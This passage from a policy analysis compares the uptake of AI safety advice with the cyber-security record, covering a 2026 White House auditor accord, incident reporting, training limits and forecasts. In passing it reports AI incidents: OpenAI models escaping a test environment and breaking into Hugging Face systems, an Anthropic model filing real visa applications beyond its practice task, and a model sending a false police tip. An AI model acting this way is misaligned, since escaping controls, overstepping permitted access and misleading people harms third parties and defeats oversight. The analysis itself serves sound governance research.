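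The accord contained no dates. On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on dates, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

| Date | What each company promised | What it can do and still keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give the job to safety staff it already has |
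| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Sign a contract before the auditor has examined anything |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Put the controls themselves off until later |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write standards that are easy to meet |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Try to arrange the meeting and fail |

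The right-hand column is a pessimistic reading, and a company that takes the accord seriously could do much more. The plan for controls does have a fairly clear purpose, which addresses what went wrong in the summer. It is meant to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

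The outside auditors are potentially the strongest part, because California's legislators had removed the same idea from SB 53. But the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. The board committees are supposed to meet within a month of the deadline for hiring auditors, so some may have no audit to read. They may also meet on the day the minimum standards are due, before anyone can tell whether staff are following them.

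None of these deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it would be unfair to call any of the promises broken. On January 1 it should be possible to check whether each company has hired an auditor, which would count as adoption. Implementation would require the auditor to have enough access and time to examine the company's models, and the outcome would be fewer or less serious incidents. A company could meet every deadline before the public learned anything about implementation or the outcome.

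Microsoft and Amazon are also not among the accord's six signatories, though both made the 2023 commitments and scored fairly well.

### A British plan for growth

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan shows how much faster a government can act on advice it wants. The government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, for a plan to support AI companies and use more AI in public services. He made 50 recommendations in January 2025, and the government agreed to carry out all of them, according to Deloitte's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan*. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that the government had met its commitments on 38 of them.

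The government tracked its own progress, using a public dashboard built by the prime minister's data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Several of the successes the government described were early steps. It had chosen five "growth zones" for data centers but said that it still had to move them "from designation to delivery". It had also helped to provide a million AI courses, toward a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li, a business professor, complained that the government was measuring activity and wanted to know whether the economy had gained anything.

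Even with a stricter count, the government would have done a lot in a year, and some of that work was on safety. It gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 advanced models. This was real implementation, but of safety work that places little burden on AI companies. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had still not introduced a bill to do this when it published its progress report in January 2026.

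The United States has also put a powerful body in charge of carrying out its advice on growth. In January 2026, the director of the White House science office told Congress that the White House was coordinating work on Trump's AI Action Plan across the government. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

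These comparisons are somewhat unfair to safety advice. Clifford wrote for ministers who already wanted growth, and many of his recommendations were for the government to spend money or help companies build things. A safety panel may have to persuade a reluctant government to impose costs on those companies.

The table shows where the main recommendations and promises stood in early December 2026. The last three rows are mainly about growth or competition.

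| Recommendation or promise | Date | Owner | Mandate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards to high-risk AI systems (European experts) | 2019 | Companies and regulators | AI Act | Adopted in 2024; main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons (US national security commission) | 2021 | The president | None | Adopted as policy in 2022; agreed with China in 2024 |
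| Keep eight safety and trust commitments (White House) | 2023 | 16 companies | None | Average score of 53 percent on public evidence, end of 2024 |
| Report harm and near misses involving AI (US advisory committee) | November 2023 | No clear federal owner | None at federal level | White House task force asked companies for reports in October 2026 |
| Publish safety frameworks (Seoul summit) | May 2024 | 20 companies | None in the promise itself; California and the EU now require some frameworks | 12 published by November 2025, with a median score of 18 percent |
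| Create an international scientific panel (UN advisory board) | September 2024 | UN General Assembly | General Assembly resolution | Panel created in 2025; members approved in 2026 |
| Publish safety practices and report incidents (California experts) | June 2025 | AI developers and state officials | SB 53, with fines | In force since January 2026; effect on safety unknown |
| Have outsiders evaluate models (California experts) | June 2025 | AI developers | Duty to describe any use of evaluators, but not to hire them | Partly adopted |
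| Form safety teams and hire outside auditors (White House accord) | September 2026 | Six companies | None | Due December 31, 2026 |
| Set minimum standards for controls (White House accord) | September 2026 | Six companies | None | Due January 31, 2027 |
| Invest heavily in AI for national security (US national security commission) | 2021 | Congress and the president | None | Partly implemented; share unknown |
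| Carry out 89 recommendations on AI policy (House task force) | December 2024 | Congress | None | Leaders introduced a package of more than 20 proposals; no comprehensive law |
| Carry out 50 actions on AI and growth (Clifford's plan) | January 2025 | UK government | None; the government agreed to all 50 | 38 met by January 2026, by the government's own count |

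## What the cyber record predicts for AI safety advice

Most AI safety recommendations are less than three years old, so it is too early to tell which have failed and which are merely late. But each of the four explanations for why cyber recommendations go unimplemented leads to a prediction about AI, though any of these predictions could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
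|---|---|---|
| Those who could act do not bear the cost | Companies adopt safeguards that protect themselves before safeguards that slow their products | Several competing companies accept a costly delay for a year or more, with no law and no customers demanding it |
| Agencies and Congress resist change | Advice stalls if nobody owns it or has a budget for it | Advice without an owner moves as fast as similar advice with one |
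| Only disasters bring action | Binding rules follow visible harm | Congress passes binding rules in a quiet year, or a deadly incident brings none within two years |
| The advice is at fault | Companies adopt vague requests in name only | Auditors find that companies with vague promises have done as much as companies with precise duties |

AI developers face much the same externality as power companies do. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, thought "privatized profits but socialized harms" pushed developers to rush ahead and spend too little on safety. The evidence so far is mixed. Companies that made the 2023 commitments got their lowest scores on protecting model weights. If self-interest decided everything, this should have been one of their best scores, because a thief who copied the weights would hurt the developer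 badly. Secrecy may explain part of the low score.

The organizational view has had a small success. In 2023 an advisory committee recommended a federal system for reporting harm from AI, but for almost three years no one was clearly responsible for the idea. In October 2026 the White House task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing such a system (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

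The same episode partly supports the view that only disasters bring action. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The White House accord followed within three months. But California had passed SB 53 about ten months before the incident, and the accord contained only voluntary promises.

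Vague advice is already a problem for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organizations define, classify and report AI incidents inconsistently. RUSI's 2025 commentary *AI and Cyber* made the more serious charge that people were exaggerating AI's danger to computer security, as they had once exaggerated the danger of cyber war. It criticized writers on the subject for relying on words like "could" and "may". That was fair in 2025, but AI agents have since broken into real companies, though warnings of much larger disasters are still speculative.

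All four explanations predict that binding limits on training will come slowly, so a long delay would not show which one is right. It would be more useful to watch cases where their predictions differ. If incentives matter most, companies should quickly adopt a cheap safeguard even when no official is responsible for it. If organization matters most, that safeguard should stall, while an expensive one with a powerful official behind it should go ahead.

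### How far the comparison holds

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) compares the two fields. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would work out which defenses prevented attacks and charge careful customers less. But victims hid many attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, which gave companies little reason to improve their security. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 still surprised insurers.

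Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble, and they want governments to require incident reports and audits now instead of waiting another decade. They concede that many AI failures are accidents, which should be easier to predict than deliberate attacks, but they think the technology changes too quickly for this to help much, except in narrow uses where companies have used AI for some time.

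Some differences between the two fields should help AI safety advice get implemented faster. CISA's draft rule on reporting cyber attacks might cover 316,000 organizations, while six companies signed the AI accord. A few officials met with all six together in December. Polls also show that most Americans are worried about AI, and voters have probably never worried as much about network security.

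Having a small number of companies can also be an obstacle, because on Olson's theory six large companies should find it much easier to organize against a costly rule than thousands of small ones would. Some of the danger also comes from outside the six. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device.

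The AI companies' public position also has no precedent in the cyber record. In 2012 the US Chamber of Commerce fought even voluntary security standards, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

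These statements may be sincere, but asking for a law is easier than obeying one. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a law that slows everyone removes that disadvantage. The law might also burden smaller competitors more than the companies that proposed it. We will learn more from whether the companies support a particular bill once they know what complying would cost.

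Competition with China, however, works against testing AI models before release. According to AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up With AI*, some people credited David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, with persuading President Trump to drop a version of an executive order on such testing, over concern that it would help China catch up. The order Trump signed on June 2 shortened the voluntary testing period to 30 days. At the accord's announcement, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

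The largest technology companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centers, and Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Investors who have paid for rapid growth have a reason to oppose a rule that would slow it. Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, think this conflict is overstated, because security requirements have often led to better technology. They may be right about safeguards that customers want, such as data protection, but it is harder to see how a company would recover the cost of a limit on training.

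Another obstacle is the lack of an accepted measure of how safe a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the industry base its limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). But perplexity measures ability, so two models with the same score could differ in whether they would leave their test environment without permission. The lack of a good measure also delayed the Pentagon's assessment of its networks after 1996.

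Nuclear weapons are the other common comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Both technologies have peaceful and military uses and could do enormous harm. But governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, and no event has united governments about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what would not work. RAND, a research organization, similarly concluded that no past technology is a perfect model for AI but that several offer lessons.

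Together, the differences suggest that companies and governments will adopt AI safety advice faster than they adopted cyber advice. Public worry and a few willing companies make it easier to get promises, but they do less to solve the problems of measurement and competition, which mostly arise when someone tries to keep those promises.

### Why delay costs more

A simple formula shows how much a government's speed matters. Let h be the chance that it implements a given recommendation in any one year. The share implemented after t years is then

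1 − (1 − h)^t

After five years, the government will have implemented about 23 percent of its recommendations if h is 5 percent, and 76 percent if h is 25 percent. Both values of h are only illustrations. The 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks passed 20 years after the National Research Council suggested compulsory reporting. One success in 20 years would imply an h of about 5 percent, but a single case is a poor basis for an estimate.

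A constant h is also unrealistic. Governments carry out the easy recommendations first, so h falls for those that remain, and a disaster can raise it suddenly. If h is 2 percent in an ordinary year and 40 percent in the year after a disaster, the chance of implementation within five years is about 10 percent with no disaster, but 45 percent if one of the five years follows a disaster. The formula also leaves out reversals, which have undone several cyber recommendations.

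Delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly, because the advice may be out of date before anyone follows it. To include this in the model, let d be the chance each year that an unimplemented recommendation becomes obsolete. The chance that the government acts in time is then h ÷ (h + d − hd).

| Yearly chance that the government acts (h) | Yearly chance that the advice becomes obsolete (d) | Chance of acting in time |
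|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 5% | 30% | 15% |
| 25% | 30% | 53% |

In this example, a government facing the faster technology has to be five times as likely to act each year to do about as well as before.

The advice to ship products with protections switched on was still good 13 years later, when Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default. Advice about AI may not stay useful for that long. Congress passed the cyber reporting law in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and most companies still did not have to comply with it by the time AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

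The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's largest effects on the economy and society will take decades, because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. If so, delay is less worrying for harms that depend on widespread use, since governments have more time to prepare for them. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI and did not depend on customers adopting anything.

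### Three kinds of advice

Outside audits, incident reporting and limits on training differ in most of the ways that mattered in the cyber record.

| | Outside audits | Incident reporting | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to companies | Moderate: fees, staff time and access to secrets | Low to file a report, but it could help someone sue | High: slower progress and possibly lost customers |
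| Owner | The companies, with a White House task force following up | Emil Michael for the federal system; state and European officials for theirs | None |
| Mandate | None at federal level | Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union; no federal law | None |
| Deadline | December 31, 2026, to hire an auditor; none to finish an audit | 15 days for most incidents in California; no known date for the federal system | None |

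The six companies that signed the accord will probably hire outside auditors more or less on time, because a contract is cheap and the task force is still meeting with the companies. There is roughly an 85 percent chance that at least five of the six will have publicly confirmed hiring an auditor by January 31, 2027.

The audits are much less certain to reveal anything important. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. No audit today goes beyond the lowest, at which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly examines particular systems. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the company as a whole. The top two would let an auditor rule out progressively more kinds of deception, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at those levels.

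Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may go easy on a company if it hopes for more work or continued access. Laboratories that tested products under the Common Criteria had the same incentive. Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies only after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want similar oversight for AI auditors.

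They also point out that companies change AI systems so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The Orange Book evaluators had trouble keeping up with products that changed far more slowly. Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, called sixty years of computer security standards and testing "at best a partial success" (Baker, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*).

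The industry has not agreed on how much outsiders should examine. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, published a report on outside assessments that left out broader audits. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has gone further and started working with outside evaluators who are supposed to get roughly the same access as employees.

There is about a 30 percent chance that, by December 31, 2027, at least three of the six companies will have published an outside auditor's conclusions, based on confidential information, about their overall safety practices. If all six have done so by then without a law requiring it, that would be good evidence against the view that companies avoid safeguards that expose or slow them.

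**Incident reporting** has the best prospects of the three, because it costs companies little and several governments already require it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws that cover it. Industry objections will probably also be weaker than those to the cyber rule, which would apply to far more organizations.

Writing a reporting duty that covers the right incidents has been harder. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that European law required the notification but may not cover future incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 reporting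 provisions in force, some borrowed from older rules on matters like data breaches. An AI system could cause severe harm without triggering any of those older rules.

The new federal practices are voluntary, but they define the problem more directly. They cover cases in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. Hoefer thinks one case involving an Anthropic model fits this description. The model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model went to the real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The practices also cover near misses, which create a clear risk of such an incident without becoming one.

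A company can't report an incident it has not noticed. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before the discovery. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

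Companies also have reason to fear candor, since a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what they knew. Aviation partly addresses this problem by having NASA collect confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends a similar separation between reporting and liability for AI. The cyber reporting law took a similar approach by keeping reports out of enforcement cases.

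California will probably publish its first summary of AI incident reports by December 31, 2027 (about 85 percent), because the law requires it and a state office is responsible for it. The summary may contain few incidents if the reporting threshold doesn't change.

A federal reporting duty is less likely. A House member introduced a bill on June 25, 2026, that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), so Congress has at least one proposal ready if another incident prompts it to act. There is perhaps a 25 percent chance that a federal law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents or dangerous capabilities will pass by the end of 2027. That is several times the yearly rate the cyber reporting law would suggest, because the recent incidents, the state laws and the small number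 of companies make passage more likely. The chance that companies will have to comply by then is lower, perhaps 10 percent, because an agency would probably have to write detailed rules first.

**Limits on training.** Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait and has delayed its next large training run by about six weeks.

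In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
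| A 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the 60- to 90-day period are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that a company will do much less on its own than it asks governments to require. That fits the incentive view well, although Anthropic did accept some delay that no law required.

The experts also disagree about what to ask for. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. A legislator who wanted to follow expert advice would first have to decide whose. No agency is ready to enforce either proposal.

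An agreement with China would be harder still. Hatz describes the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. If the United States proposed a limit on AI while it was ahead, China could easily object for the same reason. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed think governments could at least monitor the advanced chips that large training runs need, as they monitor uranium. Amodei mentions that the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on.

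There is only about a 5 percent chance that a federal law will limit the training of AI models, or their use in AI research, by December 31, 2027. A voluntary limit is more likely, with perhaps a 20 percent chance that at least two of the six companies will publicly adopt the same numerical limit by that date. Both probabilities should rise sharply if an AI system does serious and obvious harm. If Congress passes a binding limit without such an event, the law would contradict three of the four explanations, because it would impose a heavy burden, create a new authority and would not have followed a disaster.

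### A small and hand-picked sample

These forecasts draw on a nonrandom sample of a few dozen cases, most of them American. The best-documented cyber recommendations are often the ones that went unresolved for decades. The panels shared members and copied earlier advice, so they are not independent of one another. Scholars developed the four explanations partly to account for failures like these, so it is unsurprising that the explanations fit.

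Researchers who use nuclear history have the same difficulty. Hatz cites possible biases in the historical record and the problem of drawing conclusions from a single case.

A different sample could produce a very different forecast. Tama's commissions that formed without a crisis had about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted, at least in part, within two years, which implies an h of about 17 percent. For executive commissions formed after a crisis, the figure was about half, which implies an h of about 29 percent. At those rates, held constant, governments would adopt 60 percent of the first group's recommendations and 82 percent of the second group's within five years. At the cyber reporting law's h of 5 percent, they would adopt 23 percent. None of these samples is obviously the right one for AI.

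Given this objection, the difference between a 20 percent forecast and a 30 percent one deserves little weight. The objection casts less doubt on the ranking of the three kinds of advice, because the same pattern appears in the GAO's audits, Zegart's intelligence reforms and the Solarium Commission's proposals, which involved different people and counting methods. In each, the requests that took money or authority from someone powerful were implemented least often.
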